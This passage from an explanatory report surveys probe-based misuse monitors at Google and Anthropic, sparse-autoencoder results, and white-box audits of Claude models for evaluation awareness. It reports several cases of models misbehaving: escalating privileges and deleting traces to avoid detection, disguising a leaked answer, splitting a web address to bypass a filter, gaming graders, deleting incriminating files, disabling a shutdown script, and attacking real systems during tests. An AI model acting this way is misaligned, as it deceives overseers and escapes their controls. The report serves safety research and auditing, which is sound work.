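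where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. As with the deception probe, better recall hardly helps when harm is this rare, but cutting false alarms to 0.01% would raise the share to 47%.

A company that blocked every flagged conversation would block about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 90 harmful ones. Instead, it can use a cascade, in which a text classifier checks only the flagged conversations, about 1% of the traffic. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, the company blocks about 86 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. In practice, the classifier would probably make more mistakes, because the harmless conversations that a probe wrongly flags tend to be harder to classify. If it wrongly blocked 5% of them, the company would block 500 harmless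 conversations.

The ten harmful conversations that the probe missed never reach the classifier, so the cascade's recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. But a first-stage alarm only triggers a second look, so the company can tolerate more false alarms and make the probe more sensitive. If a lower threshold raised the probe's recall to 98% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, the probe would miss two harmful conversations instead of ten, and the classifier would process about 5% of the traffic.

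### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Legitimate security work makes this difficult. A student may ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask the model to check code for weaknesses. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, because activations for very long inputs take so much memory. They tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of nearly a million tokens, mostly code.

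A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, as the deception probe did. On a long input, a harmful request barely changes this average. If 100 tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights must still be divided among all the tokens, and it also did badly on long prompts.

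Using the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, false alarms on long inputs, because each additional token is another chance for a high score by accident. If that chance is one in a million at each token, independently of the others, a harmless prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens. One of the tested probes, which took the maximum of a running average, missed fewer than 2% of long attacks but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts.

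The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

s = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), for j from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score for token j, and αⱼ is the weight the probe has learned to give that token. A single odd token is less likely to trigger this probe, and a harmful passage can trigger it however long the rest of the input is.

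| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
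| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 3.7% for Flash-Lite, on a combined score that penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as these text classifiers. None of the classifiers was robust to deliberate evasion, and Kramár and colleagues do not expect their methods to make them much more robust.

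The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which is too many to block. The researchers therefore tried a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped for most settings.

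Google has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the live probes stop.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a written "constitution" of what is and isn't allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. The first version used only text classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it added 23.7% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

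The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe begins with a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers while Claude is replying. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The probe was awkward to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the training loss by

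aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over every position s in the exchange. Nearly all the weight falls on the places where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then treat the harmless beginning as harmless without penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the probe alone did almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. It also tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers. Their scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and combining the probe with one of them worked better than combining two of them.

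Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
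| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost saving is large and convincing. The evidence that the probe made the system safer is much weaker. Even if the last system were only as robust as the cascade of text classifiers, testers would find at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic advertises is relative to the original refusal rate of 0.38%. The cascade without a probe refused slightly fewer requests than the cascade with one.

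The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored real conversations but its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the cascade of text classifiers "production-grade" in the abstract of its conference version and presents probes as something the researchers explored. So there is good evidence that the probe system works on real traffic, but weaker evidence that it was already blocking users' requests.

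### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Neither company's probe uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that SAE features would help, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn superficial clues. The team tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025).

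The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent, using about 4,000 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar disguises. Some of the test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

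The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These were only about 0.002 worse than ordinary probes on familiar test prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 worse on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team acknowledges that the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. The researchers had noticed from SAE features that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected this before training, so the linear probe learned from cleaner data.

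Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested probes with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs, where they thought SAEs were most likely to help. For small training sets and unbalanced classes, they picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Including SAE probes did not improve the final result on average.

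An SAE feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature responded mainly to the English words.

SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could use every token in a prompt and ordinary probes could use only the last one. When ordinary probes could use every token too, this fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Simple probes could also reveal most of the flaws in the data that the researchers had first found using SAEs.

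The Google DeepMind team decided to cut back its work on SAEs because of these results and similar ones from other groups, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs as tools for discovery. They point out that the negative results come from tasks where people already know what concept they want, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model flatter its users. SAEs do better when researchers are trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. This distinction is reasonable, and it fits the experience of Google DeepMind's team, which found the missing questions without looking for them. But the negative results still mostly apply to monitoring, where a company knows what it wants to detect. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs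 recover few of the true features in artificial data, which is a problem for discovery too, though a feature can lead someone to a useful check without being a perfect account of the model. Researchers at Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).

Monitoring also provides a counterexample. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal details such as names and addresses from messages to its AI agents. To protect its customers' privacy, it needed a detector trained only on invented messages. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that SAE probes handled the change from invented to real messages better than ordinary probes did, and that Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs, including the large amount of Japanese text and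 the need to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts.

### Whether a probe counts as understanding

A probe can work without anyone knowing how the model works. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a score of 0.999 with a linear probe, although they don't know whether Gemma has a concept of harmful intent or the probe picks up a mixture of many other concepts. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, search through about 2,500 probe designs. One of its designs performed about as well as the probe they selected. Some of the later programs contained comments about ideas, such as "Holographic Attention", that the researchers found hard to understand.

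Anthropic compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions". This claim is stronger than the experiments support or monitoring requires, because an accurate probe may detect information that Claude doesn't use.

These monitors are strong evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, but weak evidence that an explanation of the model is useful. They depend on one modest fact about models, that a simple weighted sum of activations can reveal harmful content. The label "mechanistic interpretability" therefore matters for deciding what understanding is good for, although Google DeepMind considers it unimportant and says its new, practical approach doesn't really qualify.

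A better understanding of the model would help predict when a probe will fail. The researchers at Google DeepMind worked out why simple probes missed attacks in long prompts and used that to design better probes. But they only needed to understand how the probe combines its scores, not how Gemini recognises a cyberattack.

### What the companies would have used instead

Without probes, Anthropic could have screened conversations with the cascade of two text classifiers, which it had already built. Anthropic estimates that the probe system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which would put the text-only cascade at roughly 8%. The probe therefore reduced the compute needed for screening and probably changed the design, but there is little reason to think that Anthropic would otherwise have left the traffic unscreened.

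Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the white-box method is cheaper here, at least for a company that runs its own model and can read its activations. Google's nearest alternatives to the probe were Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would have cost more than 10,000 times as much to run on every prompt, and Flash-Lite, which missed over half of the long attacks. Google has not said which it would have chosen. A cost difference as large as the one between Flash and the probe could well determine whether a company screens all of its traffic or only a sample.

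The case for probes is weakest at Rakuten. Its probes read the activations of a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so every message has to go through that model as well as the one that answers the user. This was still 10 to 500 times cheaper than using a leading language model to find the personal details. But a much smaller text model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another. Goodfire's main argument for the probes is that a company can add new ones for other purposes at almost no extra cost, which helps only if the company has other things to detect.

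## Audits of frontier models before release

A company has to decide whether to release a model based largely on tests, because few people have used it yet. Anthropic publishes its evidence in system cards, long reports that accompany its major models. Since autumn 2025, several system cards have included an examination of the model's internals.

An audit before release can change how much people trust a test, lead them to change the tests or the training, or affect whether and how they release the model. These effects are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. For example, a developer who learns that a test is unreliable may still release the model on the planned date.

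### How Anthropic assesses a model

The process follows Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company regularly publishes a Risk Report on its models. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must also publicly discuss how the new model's capabilities and propensities change the analysis. This requirement doesn't specify the kind of evidence, so a purely behavioural assessment could satisfy it.

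Staff test several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training. One version has been trained not to refuse requests, because refusals could hide a dangerous ability. Staff run automated tests, measure how much the model helps people plan something dangerous, ask experts to probe it, and give outside groups access. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what they mean for the level of risk.

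For a misaligned model to do serious harm, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Anthropic assesses these two factors separately and applies them to six ways a model could cause disaster, such as by sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code, or copying its own weights to an outside computer. It states the result in words, and judged the risk for Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

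White-box evidence bears mainly on P(attempt), and in April 2026 it carried modest weight. Anthropic argued that its earlier models were not good enough at hiding things to pursue harmful goals without showing warning signs during use, and that nobody had seen such signs. It said the limited white-box work it had done on recent models gave it further reassurance.

Much of the evidence about alignment comes from an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model acts out a scenario from a short description. It writes the system prompt, plays the user, invents the results of the tested model's tools, and can rewind the conversation to try again. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other faults. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios. In one scenario from an earlier audit, a user of a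 coding tool gradually reveals that they want help making methamphetamine.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

In its behavioural audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the misalignment score of the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, by more than half. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model also refused or objected in about 13% of the transcripts because it suspected a test or a trick. When one simulated user kept reversing their political opinions, the model replied, "I think you're testing me".

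Models that say they are in a test rarely do anything harmful afterwards. Testers could discard the transcripts in which a model says this and score the rest, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicion. Anthropic's researchers therefore examined the model's internals to find out whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if it did not recognise them. As far as Anthropic knows, this was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release.

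The researchers first looked for changes during training by comparing the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on a middle layer, in an early snapshot and in the finished model. They used several sets of test prompts, including 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a selfish reason to misbehave. On the honeypots, the feature whose activity increased most responded to fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also became more active on the misalignment tests. The activity of all these features hardly changed on ordinary documents. On the honeypots, the researchers measured features only while the model read the prompt, so the features could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about a test.

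Another method exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers chose tokens using

amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and raising it to 1 exaggerates whatever changed. As α rose, the model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its reply. This suggests that a weaker suspicion was already present in cases where the ordinary model had not mentioned one.

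The researchers then steered the model away from recognising tests. They used fourteen directions, ten from SAE features and four from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token, and excluded transcripts that became garbled. As a control, they did the same with ten random SAE features.

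| Test | Model said it was in a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most, usually 0–5% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. The random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the rise to 8 or 9%.

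In one honeypot, the model works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Normally the model refuses, without mentioning a test. After the researchers subtracted the direction that distinguishes being tested from having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

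The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They used 1,000 replies from an earlier snapshot of the model, because too few of the finished model's replies did not mention a test. Among replies that did not mention one, the features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of the variation between replies.

### What the steering showed

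Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors. It found no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When steering made the model behave worse, the model usually went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. It called the model very likely one of the most trustworthy yet released.

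Recognition played a larger part in some tests than in others. On the honeypots, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 11% in Sonnet 4 to zero in Sonnet 4.5, and the most effective steering raised it again by 8 or 9 points, so recognising the test could explain most of the improvement. On research sabotage, the rate fell from over 40% to zero, and steering raised it by only a few points. These figures are rough, because 100 prompts can miss a failure rate of 2 or 3%, and the highest of fourteen results is probably partly due to luck.

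A more awkward problem is that steering may have changed something besides the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic admits that its directions could mix that recognition with ethical behaviour, although none of the sentence pairs mentions good or bad conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that steering with the direction that separates testing from conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic found the same in its own experiments. Steering with this direction made Sonnet 4.5 delete the files, and its reply began, "I'd be happy to help". The model may have deleted them because it was more eager to please, whether or not it still suspected a test.

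Outsiders were more suspicious of the model's good behaviour. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* says the model has apparently learned to recognise a set-up and to avoid whatever AI safety researchers dislike. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, a review on the forum LessWrong, includes the counterargument that some tests look exactly like real use, so recognising a test can't explain the model's good behaviour in them. The reply is that this is weak evidence, because a scheming model would usually misbehave only very rarely. If so, suppressing the model's recognition of tests on a few hundred prompts might not expose scheming either. The steering experiment is better evidence about a model that behaves well partly because it notices a test than about one that is waiting for a safe opportunity to misbehave.

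### Whether the audit changed the release

Anthropic would almost certainly have released Sonnet 4.5 even without the white-box audit, since its behavioural results were better than any earlier model's. But when the researchers steered an earlier snapshot, its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots was sometimes higher than Sonnet 4's. A similar result for the finished model would have been a reason to delay, although Anthropic's account of the audit gives no rate at which the company would have done so.

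The steered Sonnet 4.5's worst results were no worse than the unsteered results of models Anthropic had already released. This comparison is strict on Sonnet 4.5, because nobody had suppressed Sonnet 4's recognition of tests. But comparing a new model with an old one doesn't show that either is safe enough.

Black-box methods had already shown that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that a snapshot of the model mentioned being in an evaluation, without prompting, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo warned that this awareness might partly explain the low rates of deception it had measured. When Anthropic filtered implausible scenarios out of its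 tests, evaluation awareness fell by about 25% and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. Both changes were in the same direction as those produced by steering.

Examining the model's internals provided further evidence that it could recognise a test without saying so, and a rough estimate of how much this mattered on scenarios that are hard to make realistic. These findings mainly affected confidence in the tests. Anthropic called the finding that the model could silently recognise tests an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release.

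The next effect was on what Anthropic reported. In October 2025, it left most results from a set of blackmail, murder and fraud scenarios out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explains, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, that the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised the other scenarios without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. The model's open statements would have been reason enough to distrust the results, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit had made it more plausible that the model also recognised tests silently.

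### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The model had been able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic attributes the restriction largely to these capabilities and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. It does not cite interpretability as a reason, and no one needed to look inside the model to demonstrate what it could do.

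White-box evidence did play a formal role in an earlier decision about the same model. The model had improved so much during training that Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours. During that time, alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. One test repeated the behavioural audit while steering the model away from recognising that it was being tested. Research leaders reviewed the findings, saw no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and let staff start using the model on 24 February.

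The steered audit is one of the few white-box tests known to have been part of a go/no-go decision, since a bad result could presumably have delayed approval. The team's overall assessment favoured going ahead, however, and there is no sign that the audit changed the decision. The review also missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic thinks that 24 hours was too short, that the investigator model can't convincingly fake very long working sessions, and that the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in so few transcripts.

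### Signs of concealment

In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule they seemed to recognise and then tried to hide the violation. Anthropic examined two of these episodes using SAE features and the verbaliser half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

In one case, the model needed to edit files but lacked permission. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, by inserting the code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But while it ran the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's internals pointed to a motive that its comment had left out.

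In the other episode, the model was not supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once it saw the answer. The model then submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. Anyone reading the transcript could have caught the deception, because the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the deception that followed.

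A feature for wrongdoing can be active for different reasons, so these findings need careful interpretation. In a third episode, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model became less likely to search and more likely to refuse. Suppressing the feature also made it search less, because the idea never came up. In some other cases, moderate amplification made a bad action more likely, but strong amplification prevented it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature both brings up the idea and marks it as bad. An active feature therefore shows that the model represents an action as risky, but it could precede either the action or a refusal.

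Surprisingly, steering the model towards being peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. This is probably because the positive emotions made the model reason less before it acted.

Anthropic saw no clear case of a cover-up in the final version of the model. It attributes much of the improvement to changes in training, which it had adjusted several times with such behaviour in mind. It does not say that the features led to those changes. Its researchers found it hard to identify the particular internal mechanisms through which training affected bad behaviour. They sometimes did better by searching the training data for phrases or commands from an episode and finding examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

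### Watching the internals during training

Anthropic also used the model's internals to look for problems while training Claude Mythos Preview. It chose SAE features for a list of concerns, including deception, cheating and distress, and regularly measured their activation on a sample of training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying ones.

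In one of the transcripts they found, a coding task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting anything, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. A careful reader could have noticed the missing tool without access to the model's internals, but the feature helped pick this transcript out of a very large number.

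Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems this monitoring had found. It never used the features as a reward, so training did not directly reward the model for evading them. This is good evidence that white-box methods changed the training of a commercial model, but it is less clear how many of the problems a text-only monitor would have missed.

White-box methods also affected how much Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests. The verbaliser indicated that in about 29% of the conversations in the main behavioural audit, Claude Mythos Preview silently considered that it might be being tested. It did so in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns of real coding work. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, but the model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. Anthropic considered 29% low enough,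 together with its other evidence, to conclude that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but lacked some of these classifiers, and only a few trusted partners could use it. As with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic based the form of the release on what people might do with the model's capabilities.

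The white-box work was much more extensive this time. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of the later stages of training, and gave an AI investigator an NLA to examine the suspicious ones. In one audit transcript, the rules forbade direct internet access. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but it split the web address into fragments to get past a filter. The NLA's text for those fragments described a trick to bypass the filter.

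The researchers paid particular attention to grader awareness, which is a model's recognition that something will score its work during training. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the results showed this awareness. In most cases, the model seemed only to expect a grade. In some, it seemed to be choosing its actions to please the grader, and almost all of these came from coding tasks that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. Awareness in those tasks grew during training. A monitor that read the chain of thought flagged far fewer transcripts, and the researchers could not find grader awareness with SAEs.

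The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness. It became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward. These habits are superficial, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. They did this work on a somewhat different version of the model, and Anthropic did not change the training process in direct response to it.

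Grader awareness is therefore almost the reverse of the Sonnet 4.5 case. The NLA revealed something that a method that takes fewer resources largely missed, but nobody changed the training because of it. The steering results may have made Anthropic more comfortable leaving the training as it was. That would be a use of the finding, but it is hard to confirm.

### Measuring how realistic a test looks

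After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic had suggested that white-box measurements could show testers how good their tests were. By June 2026, it was using them to compare different kinds of test scenario. It measured evaluation awareness in three ways:

- It took the highest reading of each of three probes in a transcript and combined them into one score.
- It applied an NLA to 300 tokens from the model's turns and counted how many of the texts referred to a test.
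- It asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

The combined probe score was

s = (1/3) Σ (mᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where mᵢ is the highest reading of probe i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of such readings in real coding sessions inside Anthropic. A score of zero therefore means that, to the probes, the test looks like ordinary work.

Scenarios Anthropic built from real coding sessions produced the least awareness. They scored about the same as real sessions on the probes, but both the NLA and the follow-up question distinguished them from real use. The three measures agreed only weakly, so they may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be poor measures. A developer relying on the probes alone could have concluded that its tests were realistic enough.

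Asking the model takes far fewer resources than building an NLA, and it revealed a difference that the probes missed. But it has its own bias, because a model that reasons carefully about the question may form a suspicion it did not have while working.

Making scenarios more realistic may not solve the whole problem. Awareness rose with how suspicious a scenario was, and some scenarios, such as a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, are suspicious however well they are written. A model's behaviour in such a test is still a fair guide if the model would also suspect a test when it received the request for real, but otherwise the test may be misleading. Anthropic cannot tell which is true because it has no reliable source of real conversations with such high stakes.

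The steering results for Claude Mythos 5 were less clear than those for Sonnet 4.5. This time the controls were directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, and the researchers steered at a strength that hardly affected the quality of the model's replies. Suppressing a direction for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, but some of the controls changed misbehaviour by a similar amount. Suppressing the direction that had made Sonnet 4.5 delete the files had no more effect than the controls. It is therefore harder to attribute the rise in misbehaviour to the loss of evaluation awareness.

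In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness may help a model act on its concerns more than it helps the model notice them.

Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems. It cited the limited effects of steering, its realistic data from internal use, and the fact that earlier models had behaved after release roughly as its assessments predicted. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5 the same month. That model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour and said the trend was worth watching closely.

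### Training for the test

A test also becomes less informative if developers train a model on similar material. The honeypots on which Sonnet 4.5 scored zero were very similar to scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Anthropic also expects that the model calls out tests partly because its safety training was expanded to cover behaviour like that in some of the tests. Such training may therefore have taught the model both to behave well in these scenarios and to recognise them. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, its good score could be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

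Anthropic says it assessed Claude Mythos Preview's alignment using tools, prompts and detailed scenarios that differed from those used in training, except when it reviewed the training transcripts. It also keeps most of its audit scenarios private to keep them out of later models' training data. These precautions should stop a model from learning particular tests, but the 2026 measurements of evaluation awareness show that they don't prevent it from learning what tests look like in general.

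Testing by outsiders is only a partial check on a developer's own results. The UK AI Security Institute received a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, shortly before the release, and sent Anthropic preliminary findings. The institute had built its tests partly on an early version of Anthropic's auditing tool and on a scenario Anthropic had published. Agreement between the two sets of results is therefore weaker confirmation than if the tests had been unrelated.

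The institute has since developed methods to test whether a model acting as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. They also checked whether the models could tell the scenarios from real deployment, so that readers could take this into account when judging the sabotage results.

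## Investigations after a model misbehaved

Investigators start from something a model has already done, whereas auditors who examine a model before release look for behaviour nobody has seen yet. Investigators have to work out why the model did it, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a badly designed test caused the behaviour, the developer should redesign the test. If the model would have done much the same in a sound test, the developer has to retrain it or restrict its use.

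### A case of unclear instructions

An investigation can be simple, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script. The model's written reasoning pointed to conflicting instructions as the cause, although the behavior looked like self-preservation. When the prompt gave shutdown priority, the model complied.

Changing the prompt gave more convincing evidence than the reasoning alone, which could have been wrong or incomplete. A model determined to stay switched on would still have had that motive after the prompt changed. The result applies only to that model and situation, as Palisade's experience with OpenAI's Codex models shows, but it was enough to identify a remedy.

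### Anthropic's July account and its revision

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve secret data, the flag, from a simulated target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

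Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy was to seal the tests properly.

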